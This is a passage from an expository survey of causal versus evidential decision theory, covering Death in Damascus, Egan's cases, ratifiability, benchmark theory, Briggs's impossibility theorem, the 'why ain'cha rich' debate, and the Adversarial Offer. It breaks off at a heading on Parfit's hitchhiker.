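Going to Aleppo seems clearly right, since he will probably die either way. A causal decision theorist who deliberates ends up with a 55% probability of choosing Aleppo and a 45% probability of choosing Damascus.

It is also unclear how a resting point answers the question of what to do, since it is a state of belief about what one will do. Podgorski points out that it can't be read as advice to toss a mental coin, because the agent may be unable to randomise or may have to pay to do so. Joyce can reply by adopting David Velleman's view that a decision is a self-fulfilling belief about one's own action, but that means accepting a substantial theory of agency to solve one puzzle. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood hold that deliberation should settle on an option. Frank Arntzenius defends a model like Joyce's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both accept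 that the agent may regret whatever they end up doing, but only Arntzenius counts the regret against the act's rationality.

Deliberation also does less to bring EDT and CDT together in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem, where Huttegger used it to lead evidential agents to two boxes. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's method to a version in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Simple EDT recommends staying in Damascus to avoid that loss. Joyce's deliberator is indifferent when the chance of Death being in Aleppo is 45%. If Death is right 99% of the time, this happens when the probability of fleeing is about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not fit the payoffs.) Khan shows that evidential deliberation in Newcomb's problem ends at two boxes regardless of exactly how reflection weakens the link between act and prediction.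 In Death in Damascus the end point depends on how the link weakens, and getting EDT to agree with Joyce takes questionable assumptions.

### Whether Egan's cases are a new threat

Other defenders of CDT deny that Egan's cases show that it needs repair. Schwarz argues that CDT only superficially recommends pressing the button in Psychopath Button, because a rational agent who follows the theory would become undecided, and unsure whether they are a psychopath.

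Another reply is that Egan and CDT evaluate different decision situations. CDT assesses pressing by what Paul believes now, while Egan's verdict relies on what Paul would believe once he had chosen to press. If so, the case does not refute CDT, though it shows that CDT can recommend an act that the agent would reject after deciding on it. That difficulty concerns how intentions should change over time, and it is smaller if decision theory assesses decisions instead of acts.

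A later, more detailed defence treats Paul's options as intentions. If he forms the intention to press, he becomes confident that he is a psychopath, so his own life is now at stake and not just an improvement to the world. That gives him strong reason to reconsider, and CDT then recommends refraining. Once he intends to refrain, he has no comparably strong reason to reconsider again. Since he can foresee all this, forming the intention to press would only waste effort, and CDT recommends refraining from the start. The argument works because much more is at stake once he intends to press than once he intends to refrain. In the symmetric Death in Damascus, the man's life is at stake before and after either decision, so he has no clear point at which to stop reconsidering.

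Ahmed also thinks that Egan's cases fail, although he opposes CDT. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) argues that Egan's cases do not refute CDT if Newcomb's problem has not already done so. Ahmed later argued that anyone who follows the intuition about Psychopath Button must, in a related case, prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which makes every available choice irrational.

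A causal theorist can separate the two kinds of case with a distinction J. Dmitri Gallow draws in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. An act can reveal that the world is good or bad in ways the agent doesn't control, or that the act itself is in a position to make things better or worse. Gallow thinks that rational agents should ignore the first sort of news and heed the second. Taking one box brings good news of only the first sort, while pressing Paul's button brings bad news of the second, so on this view there is a principled reason to take two boxes and leave the button alone. But his view also requires revising CDT, so it supports Egan against the orthodox theory.

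### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's own case, published in 2014, adds an option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the man can choose his city by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. He will almost certainly die if he picks a city himself, but he has an even chance of surviving if he pays for the toss.

If the fee is 1, the coin is worth (0.5 × 1,000) − 1 = 499 wherever Death is. The cities are worth 1,000x and 1,000(1 − x) as before, and at least one of those is 500 or more for any x. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, whereas EDT values it at 499 and each city at about 0.

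Deliberating longer does not help, because the man settles at x = 0.5, where each city is worth 500 and the coin is still worth 1 less. Requiring options to be ratifiable does not help either. Tossing a free coin would be ratifiable, because once the man had decided to toss it he would have no reason to prefer either city. But if the toss carried any fee, he would do better to pick a city and keep the money, so none of his three options is ratifiable.

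A causal theorist can answer that a man who has deliberated to x = 0.5 already regards his chances as even, so he would be paying for nothing. But the man also knows that nearly everybody who reasons this way and then picks a city meets Death there, while half of those who buy the coin survive. Two-boxers have long dismissed the similar record of people who take two boxes, on the grounds that two boxes pay more in every state. That defense isn't available here, because neither city beats the coin in every state. Dicing with Death is therefore harder for causal theorists to explain away than Newcomb's problem, and it doesn't rely on a lesion or psychopathy.

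### Betting on the past and on the laws

Ahmed has also devised cases without predictors, in which the laws of nature do the predictor's job. In one, a stranger has a slip of paper with a proposition on it, and you must take one of two bets:

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

The proposition is that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. You are confident that the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. You can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether the proposition is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But anyone who takes Bet 1 shows that the proposition is false and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

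A companion case concerns the laws themselves. Suppose you are certain that a particular set of deterministic laws is true, and you will receive $1 for correctly saying whether it is. Affirming the laws looks like the only sensible choice. But on David Lewis's view, if you had acted differently, the past would have been almost entirely the same, and a small breach of the actual laws would have allowed the different act. So if you are in fact going to affirm the laws, then had you denied them, they would have been false and your denial correct. If you are in fact going to deny them, then had you affirmed them, they would have been false and your affirmation wrong. Both statements therefore have a causal expected value of q dollars, where q is your probability of affirming, and a one-cent bonus for denying is enough to make CDT recommend denying laws you are certain are true.

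*Decision and foreknowledge*, also by Gallow, offers one reply. In Gallow's version of CDT, a separate function represents what each act would tend to bring about in each possible world, and CDT weighs the results by the agent's beliefs and desires. Gallow argues that cases in which agents know the results of their choices in advance create no new problem for CDT, and that some of them are instead problems for theories of what would happen if things were different. This reply fits the bet on the laws well, since the absurd result came from Lewis's small breach. It helps less with the bet on the past, where the trouble comes from holding the past fixed, as causal theorists must do to justify taking two boxes.

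Adam Elga turned this tension into a dilemma by proving a result about the broad class of theories that assess an option by supposing that the agent takes it. No such theory can require agents both to affirm a deterministic theory they are confident of and to take two boxes in every problem like Newcomb's. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) treats the laws as a kind of predictor and rejects the proof's assumption that a causal theorist must use the "what would happen if" kind of supposition in both problems.

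Boris Kment's 2023 amendment departs further from standard CDT. It values an option by how likely things are to go well in possible worlds where you take it and everything your decision does not affect is as it actually is. If the past and the laws fix your choice, no possible world combines them with a different choice, so the amendment excludes the outcome in which you take Bet 1 and win $10, and Bet 2 is better. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, where the unaffected facts leave your choice open, the amendment still recommends taking both boxes. A drawback is that whether you should take both boxes may depend on whether you believe in determinism.

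### Learning from one's own act

The most direct repair, which Egan suggests, is to calculate with the causal beliefs one will have after acting. Mary would ask how likely she is to hit Alfred if she shoots, given the news that she does shoot. That probability is low, so she would refrain. It might seem that she could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since she would still be considering effects.

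A result from Gibbard and Harper's original paper, which Fusco revived and strengthened for a 2017 conference whose proceedings went online in 2025, shows that she could not. Let C be the claim that if act a were done, state s would result. Gibbard and Harper assume two things about such claims:

- If C is true and a is done, then s results.
- Either s would result if a were done, or s would fail to result if a were done.

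It follows that whenever a is actually done, C is true exactly when s is. Therefore:

P(C | a) = P(C and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

The last term is the weight that EDT uses. Someone who follows CDT with the beliefs they will have after acting is following EDT and takes one box.

Lewis rejected the second assumption because it is doubtful for chancy acts such as coin tosses. Fusco replaces claims about what would result with claims about what the chances would be. A similar assumption is more plausible for these claims, and the collapse recurs.

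Fusco considers two replies for causal theorists. The first is that Egan's argument is really the familiar evidential one, which they can reject as they did in Newcomb's problem. Fusco prefers the second, which questions whether people who learn what they have done should update their causal beliefs by conditionalizing on the act. We don't seem to treat every sentence that way. Someone who had ruled out rain and now accepts that it might rain should give rain some probability, but conditionalizing can't raise a probability from zero. Perhaps accepting a claim about what the chances would be also constrains belief directly. Fusco offers this as a start, and admits that the argument behind Egan's cases is hard to answer.

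The proof applies when the act the agent learns about is also the act they are assessing. The remaining repairs all compare the act the agent learns about with some other act, and the proof does not cover such comparisons. Below, V_A(B) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have on learning that they choose A.

### Requiring ratifiable options

In this notation, A is ratifiable if V_A(A) is at least as high as V_A(B) for every alternative B. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem and taking one is not, so a rule that permits only ratifiable options keeps CDT's verdict there. But the rule needs a supplement for cases like Death in Damascus, which have no ratifiable options. Forbidding every option in such cases would leave the man with no rational choice, while permitting every option would permit Mary to shoot.

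Cases with exactly one ratifiable option are worse. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden published this one in 2016, with a perfectly reliable demon who fills three crates according to its prediction:

| | Demon predicts A | Demon predicts B | Demon predicts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If you choose A, you should expect that B would have paid 1 more. If you choose B, you should expect that C would have paid 1 more. If you choose C, all the crates are empty, so you have nothing to regret. C is therefore the only ratifiable option, but everyone who chooses it gets nothing, while people who choose A get 1,000. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware follower of CDT is committed to C.

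### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood's benchmark theory, published in 2013, scores each option against a standard instead of testing whether the option is best given that the agent takes it. In its simplest form, the standard is the average value of all the options, given the news that the agent takes the option being assessed. In Newcomb's problem, with values in thousands of dollars, one box scores 1,000 − 1,000.5 = −0.5 and two boxes score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the version of Death in Damascus with family in Aleppo, Aleppo scores 100 − 550 = −450 and Damascus scores 0 − 550 = −550. The theory recommends two boxes and Aleppo, the combination that Egan's readers wanted.

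The theory goes wrong when there are three options. Egan had discussed a case of this structure, which he credited to Anil Gupta, and Podgorski retells it with Death's relatives, who are holding a reunion in Babylon:

| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

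The theory recommends Babylon, even though Babylon is never better than another city and is usually much worse. If the man goes to Babylon, all three cities are equally bad, so Babylon meets its benchmark exactly. Aleppo falls about 266 short of its benchmark, and Damascus about 366 short. Babylon is also the only ratifiable option, so this case counts against the previous repair too.

Wedgwood was aware of the problem and excluded options that do not deserve to be taken seriously, dominated ones in particular, before calculating the benchmark. R. A. Briggs pointed out that this exclusion fails if the bad option is made very slightly better. If dying in Babylon is worth −0.99999999999 when Death predicts Babylon, Babylon is no longer dominated, and the theory again makes it the only rational choice. Podgorski adds that EDT would also recommend taking two boxes if it could first exclude dominated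 options.

Robert Bassett's objection of 2015 needs only two options. In a case with the structure he discusses, a predictor who foresees A puts $10,000 in box A. A predictor who foresees B puts $1,000 in box B and has already paid $1 million into the agent's bank account. With values in thousands of dollars:

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 1,000 |
| Take B | 0 | 1,001 |

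Each option is the better one if the agent chooses it, and Bassett thinks both are rational. Benchmark theory permits only A, because A beats its benchmark by 5 and B beats its benchmark by only 0.5. EDT permits only B. Intuition is less decisive here than in Babylon, and a benchmark theorist can say that B's appeal comes from the money already in the bank, which the choice cannot affect.

### Briggs's impossibility result

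Briggs's *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) explains why repairs keep facing new counterexamples. It treats a decision as an election in which the candidates are the options and the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option. The self who has chosen A ranks the options by V_A, the self who has chosen B by V_B, and so on. A decision theory combines these rankings into an overall value O for each option.

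As Podgorski restates the result, no overall value can satisfy both of these conditions:

- *Pareto condition.* For any options A and B, if V_X(A) ≥ V_X(B) for every option X, and V_X(A) > V_X(B) for some X, then O(A) > O(B).
- *Self-sovereignty.* Take two decision problems, with valuations V and V′ and overall values O and O′. For any options A and B, if V_A(X) = V′_A(X) and V_B(X) = V′_B(X) for every X, then O(A) > O(B) if and only if O′(A) > O′(B).

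The Pareto condition is a form of dominance. Self-sovereignty means that only the self who chose A and the self who chose B have a say in how A compares with B. A small example shows why the two conditions conflict:

| | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A ranks above B in the first two columns. If it did in the third too, the Pareto condition would require O(A) > O(B). By self-sovereignty, the third column makes no difference, so O(A) > O(B) in the actual case as well. By the same reasoning, the last two columns give O(B) > O(C), and the first and third give O(C) > O(A), but no three numbers can satisfy all three inequalities.

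Every theory of this form must therefore break one of the conditions. EDT breaks the Pareto condition in Newcomb's problem, and benchmark theory without its exclusion clause breaks it in Babylon. CDT satisfies the Pareto condition so long as the agent gives every option some probability, but it breaks self-sovereignty, because its comparison of two options can depend on how likely the agent is to choose a third. Briggs doesn't conclude that decision theory is hopeless, since in most decisions the possible future selves agree and all the plausible rules give the same verdict. The theorem doesn't settle which condition to give up. Dominance has more intuitive support than self-sovereignty, which might count in favour of CDT, but anyone who chooses CDT for that reason must accept the problems it has in Dicing with Death and Egan's cases.

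### Graded and tournament rules

Several philosophers have since treated ratifiability as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no test. For two options, David Barnett's graded ratifiability gives A a score of V_A(A) − V_A(B), gives B a score of V_B(B) − V_B(A), and prefers the option with the higher score. Gallow's revision of CDT also uses degrees. Pruss (2025) arrived at Barnett's rule independently and tested it on a puzzle. Box A holds $60 if the predictor predicted B and $10 otherwise. Box B holds $50 if the predictor predicted A and nothing otherwise. Neither choice is ratifiable, since a person who takes A should expect B to hold $40 more, and a person who takes B should expect A to hold $60 more. The rule therefore recommends A. Pruss also gives a separate argument for A. If A held $50 or nothing, the boxes would be on a par, and the real box A holds $10 more in either case.

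Graded ratifiability also recommends taking both boxes and recommends that Mary not shoot, and it doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to choose any option. But Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that it can forbid the option an agent is going to take even when that option has the best prospects. In Bassett's boxes, for example, someone sure of taking B should think that B pays $1,000 more than A, and EDT also favours B, yet graded ratifiability requires A. Podgorski suggests an amendment that would permit both options whenever both are ratifiable.

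Extending the rule to three or more options is harder. Podgorski proves that if adding an option never changes how two others compare, and if the theory gives each option an overall value based on the V figures, then the comparison between A and B can depend only on V_A(A) and V_B(B), the values EDT uses. A causal theory of this form must therefore let an added option change how existing ones compare, which is how adding Babylon caused a problem.

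Podgorski's solution does without overall values and compares options in pairs. A defeats B if V_A(A) − V_A(B) is greater than V_B(B) − V_B(A). The permissible options are those in the smallest group that defeats everything outside it. In Dicing with Death, the coin scores −1 against Aleppo, because if you choose the coin, going to Aleppo would have saved the fee. Aleppo scores −499 against the coin, so the coin defeats it. The coin defeats Damascus by the same margin, which makes it the only permissible option. In the Babylon case, the only permissible option is Aleppo. On Podgorski's theory, adding an impermissible option never changes which others are permissible.

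The three-crate case is the hard one for the tournament rule. B defeats A, C defeats B, and A defeats C, so all three are permissible. Without C, only B would be permissible, so adding C makes A permissible even though B is never worse than A. Podgorski accepts this result and thinks the case is puzzling enough to excuse it. But people who choose one of the crates collect 1,000, while people who choose either of the other two collect nothing. The rule ranks all three equally, so one-boxers will not consider it much of an improvement on CDT.

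There may be no version of CDT that removes instability with less serious drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gallow argues that any theory that removes instability must reject the sure-thing principle, a relative of dominance, and Rhys Borchert and Spencer argue that solutions to instability are hard to reconcile with taking two boxes.

CDT also has problems if left unrepaired. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a three-option problem in which orthodox CDT appears to violate a principle about choosing in stages. For example, if a diner may order steak from a menu of chicken, steak and fish, they should also be permitted to decline the fish when the waiter offers it first and only then offers chicken or steak. Breaking this principle leaves causal agents open to exploitation, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, where they willingly buy a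 losing deal. Gallow thinks the violation is only apparent, because a choice between two options is not always part of the larger choice among three, even when its options look the same as two of the three.

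## Whether earning more is the test of a theory

Much of the case against CDT so far has been that its followers end up worse off, with less money in Newcomb's problem or a lower chance of survival in Dicing with Death. These objections assume that a theory is mistaken if its followers predictably do worse than other people.

### The argument and the causalist reply

One-boxers, wrote Lewis in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version of the argument by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price. With its conclusion spelled out, it runs:

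1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this, including the person choosing.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. CDT recommends taking both boxes, so it recommends the foreseeably worse option.
5. It is irrational to take an option that foreseeably does worse, so CDT is mistaken.

Causalists accept that one-boxers get richer, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because their closed boxes were already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already argued that someone who can predict irrational behaviour and wants to reward it can make irrational people rich.

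Lewis hoped that one-boxers would at least accept this moral, but found that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that the million will go to people who choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Anyone who believes the announcement has evidence that such a choice brings a million. EDT therefore recommends the choice that was supposed to be irrational by its own standard, so the story is inconsistent. An evidentialist can thus deny that a predictor could openly make irrational people rich, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

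Wells supports the causalist reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the closed box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers get much richer. But anyone who knows their own eye colour should take both. Bluecomb shows that people can get richer because they had better opportunities, even if they did not choose better. It does not show that this happens in Newcomb's problem, since EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, where players learn nothing new about their eyes from their choice.

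### Which players to compare

In a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, traces the dispute to a disagreement about which comparison is fair. With the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the average winnings are:

| | With the boxes one-boxers face | With the boxes two-boxers face |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
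| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxer compares what the two players receive, $900,000 and $101,000. The two-boxer objects that the one-boxer had better boxes to choose from, and compares the options within each column, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Gallow's two-boxer eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create from the situation they face, not how much they end up with.

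In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Schwarz argues that there is no neutral way to decide between these comparisons. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to get rich. Earnings are informative only if the people compared face the same choice. Ahmed thinks two people face the same choice if they have the same information, while Schwarz also requires that everything outside their control be the same, including the contents of the closed box. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his standard without begging the question, and thinks Ahmed can't justify his either.

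### Cases in which evidentialists earn less

Judging theories by earnings would sometimes count against EDT. In Arntzenius's betting case, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because that bet pays more if you win and loses less if you lose. EDT's followers therefore lose an average of $0.70 per bet, while CDT's followers bet on the Yankees and gain an average of $0.70.

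Ahmed and Price responded in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) that the example is subtly incoherent. Ahmed also argues that only what bettors can foresee from their own evidence matters, and that someone who knows their bet will win can foresee that a bet on the Red Sox will pay more. Schwarz objects that working out what is foreseeable in this way just means applying EDT's formula, so the argument for EDT assumes EDT.

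In Wells's case against EDT, everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and the player will take the box for free, and leaves it off if the box holds the bill and the player will pay for the box. Otherwise, a second coin determines whether the light is on. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

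Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box guarantees the cheque and a net gain of $3,000, while EDT values taking it for free at about $2,667. If the light is off, EDT values paying at about −$3,667 and not paying at −$4,000. An evidential agent who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever the light shows, wasting $3,000. The agent foresees this, so it spends $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

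Weatherson designed a game to avoid Ahmed's objection that the two agents start with different beliefs. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that foresaw the player's plan then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, EDT recommends Down, because players who plan to say Down then get 44, and those who plan to say Up average 34. But saying Up only after heads reveals to the demon how the coin landed, and EDT's followers average 42 across heads and tails. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up both times, so the demon has to guess at random, and its followers average 127.

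Most of that advantage comes from a prize of 400 for fooling the demon after heads. If the prize were less than 60, EDT's followers would do better, although the prize is irrelevant to what to do after tails, where the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument from riches, but does not claim that the game refutes EDT.

### Fair problems

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Newcomb's predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, rather than rewarding irrationality, as causalists often say in reply. This is the idea behind a fair problem, in which the payoffs depend only on what agents do or would do, not on which theory they follow.

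The Alignment Forum entry *fair problem class* gives an example of a fair problem and an unfair one. Offering $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. Offering $10 to agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to agents that choose X because they want money, is unfair because two agents can do the same thing and receive different amounts. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test. Schwarz describes an unfair dinner, where people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu and people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Greene sets unfair problems aside, just as nobody would judge a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisoned all the patients who received it.

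Fairness does not settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because a causalist can agree that the predictor ignores people's theories and still say that two-boxers face worse boxes. It also does not guarantee that one theory will always earn the most. Timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason as FDT. Suppose a predictor simulates a TDT agent, fills the closed box if the simulated agent takes one box, and then offers the same boxes to everybody. TDT agents take one box and get $1,000,000, while CDT agents take both and get $1,001,000. The problem is fair by the definition because each act pays every player the same amount, even though the predictor used a particular theory to set it up.

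### The Adversarial Offer

CDT's followers do worse than others in Newcomb's problem, but they still gain $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a fair problem in which CDT's followers could keep their money but would choose an option that loses some on average. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

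A buyer finds $3 in the box only if the seller was wrong, so the average result is (0.25 × $3) − $1 = −$0.25. CDT instead uses the buyer's beliefs, before choosing, about what the seller predicted. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted the first box and the second, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. CDT therefore values buying at least one of the boxes at (0.5 × $3) − $1 = $0.50 or more and recommends buying, while EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

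The causalist reply to the argument from riches is less help here. Two-boxers can say that they made the best of the boxes they were offered, but a buyer can't say this when the seller has correctly predicted the purchase, because the other box holds $3. A causalist can still point out that people who buy nothing usually leave two full boxes behind, so none of the buyer's options is ratifiable.

The loss becomes certain if the seller adds an earlier stage. She makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what they will do on Tuesday. A causal agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay the $0.20. They could have kept all their money by refusing both offers.

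Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies:

- *Nobody could predict the buyer well enough.* The seller needs only a slight edge over chance. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT would still value a box at $0.05 or more, and she would gain $0.055 per sale on average. People are predictable enough for a rock-paper-scissors program to have won 61% more rounds than it lost, and anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. A buyer with a coin is harder to exploit, but if the seller can see the buyer toss it, she can empty the boxes in response.
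- *Agents may reasonably change their minds over time.* CDT advises paying to commit to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines you, and taking both afterwards. Causalists can defend the change because the examination ends the agent's influence over the closed box. But no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday.
- *CDT could choose a whole policy on Monday.* This avoids the certain loss, but the one-stage offer still loses money on average. It also makes the verdict in Newcomb's problem depend on trivial earlier decisions. Someone who had to decide whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined them would now have to take one box.
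- *The buyer could use several sets of probabilities.* If the buyer judges each box by the set that is worst for it, both boxes look bad and the buyer declines. This rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The last reply seems the most promising for a causalist, though it means giving up the standard rule of maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

### Newcomb insurance

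Ahmed also uses a two-stage problem to attack the reasoning behind two-boxing. Schwarz explains it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The player first chooses one box or two, but the open box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one box. Before seeing the contents, the player must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. The combined results are:

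| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is nearly always right, so once players have chosen their boxes, CDT recommends betting that it was right this time. Players who foresee this can take one box or two, depending on what they think the prediction was. Either way, they would have made $50 more by choosing the opposite at both stages, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that if it is irrational to take one box when taking both is certain to pay more, it should be equally irrational to follow one sequence of choices when another is certain to pay more. CDT satisfies the first principle but not the second, which Ahmed thinks leaves the first "completely unmotivated".

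Schwarz answers that people control only the choice they are making now, and should treat their later choices like those of another person. Two prisoners who betray each other may both wish that both had kept silent, but neither could have brought that about alone. A drawback of this defence is that CDT's advice depends on whether the player makes the two choices together or one after the other, even if the player learns nothing in between. The defence could also excuse paying on Monday to cancel the Adversarial Offer, but it could not excuse buying a box in the one-stage version.

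In the insurance puzzle, if the predictor is reliable, taking one box and betting that the prediction is accurate brings $125, the most anyone can expect. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends doing this, so the puzzle doesn't show CDT's followers ending up poor. But it does cast doubt on the causalist's explanation of why two-boxing is right.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene suggests comparing decision theories as a scientist compares treatments, by changing one thing and holding everything independent of it fixed. If one changes the act, the contents of the closed box stay fixed and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If one changes the player's decision theory before the prediction, a theory that recommends taking only the closed box earns about $1 million. Greene favours changing the theory, arguing that it is odd to count an agent's rationality as a handicap.

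Even if earning more is the test, EDT's success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise. If players can see into both boxes before choosing, EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories end up poor. A successful theory would have to recommend taking one box in either version and also allow Susan to smoke in the smoking lesion case, where neither her act nor the theory she follows affects the lesion.

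Greene finds three existing candidates unsatisfactory. David Gauthier's theory follows the plan that was best at some earlier time, but doesn't specify which time. Edward McClennen's requires the agent to have actually made a resolution earlier, so it doesn't help people who had no warning of the prediction. Christopher Meacham's follows the strategy that looks best given the agent's beliefs before any evidence, and its verdict depends on the probability those beliefs give to the prediction being still to come. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem. He also accepts, as a limit on the method, that if the predictor acted before the agent was born, the agent's adopting a theory cannot have influenced the prediction, and the experiment instead tests whatever produced the agent.

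In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), the statistician Sjölander imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and proposes judging each theory by the average utility it would produce. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the sum in the open box, z the possible prize in the closed one, and Δ how much more often the predictor would foresee two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Switching the population from EDT to CDT gains x per person from the open box and loses an average of zΔ per person from the closed one, so CDT does better if Δ < x/z.

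With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, and these don't change when people adopt a new theory, Δ is zero and CDT earns more. If the predictor can detect the effects of the theory, for instance in brain activity, EDT earns more as long as Δ exceeds 0.1 percentage points. The usual description of the predictor as "highly accurate" does not settle which case applies.

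Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximise their own utility instead of the population average. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining. In Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone smokes, and 60% get the better result. Under personal decision theory, people choose whichever option is better for them, so everyone gets the better result. Sjölander proves that his theory is optimal by his measure if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. The first condition is very demanding because agents must know exactly how each option would turn out for them. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition. The comparison also depends on defining CDT by population averages, and Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand it in the personal way. His model covers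 only single decisions by people who act independently, and he leaves more complex interactions for later work.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

Interactions between agents create a further puzzle for the view that success measures rationality. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting because a defector gets more whatever the other player does. Updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looked best before any observation. Agents that follow TDT or UDT may cooperate because they expect similar agents to reason the same way.

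Suppose that 95% of a population follows UDT and 5% follows CDT. Everybody knows the proportions, but nobody can tell which theory a partner follows. Random pairs play once. The UDT agents all cooperate, because that earns them an average of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, while all defecting would earn them only 1. The CDT agents defect and average (0.95 × 5) + (0.05 × 1) = 4.8. The problem is fair, and a CDT agent in this population would not want to become a UDT agent. This undercuts a major argument for UDT, which is that agents who started with CDT would want to change.

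One reply is that group size explains the difference in earnings. If two groups can each coordinate internally and care only about their own members, the smaller one gains by defecting against the larger. But reversing the proportions does not give UDT the same advantage. If only 5% of the population followed UDT, they would average 0.15 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they would defect and earn no more than everyone else.

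Others reply that an agent always does better as the exception among others who expect it to act as they do, and that this should not count against UDT. On Sjölander's measure, UDT would win easily, because a population of only UDT agents averages 3 and one of only CDT agents averages 1. A policymaker choosing a theory for everyone would therefore pick UDT, but a single agent choosing only for itself, in a population that already follows UDT, would earn more with CDT.

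## Choosing policies in transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

When players can see into both of Newcomb's boxes, followers of both EDT and CDT end up with little money because of how they will respond to what they see. Many of the best-known cases of this kind, and the theories meant to handle them, come from LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009.

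### Parfit's hitchhiker

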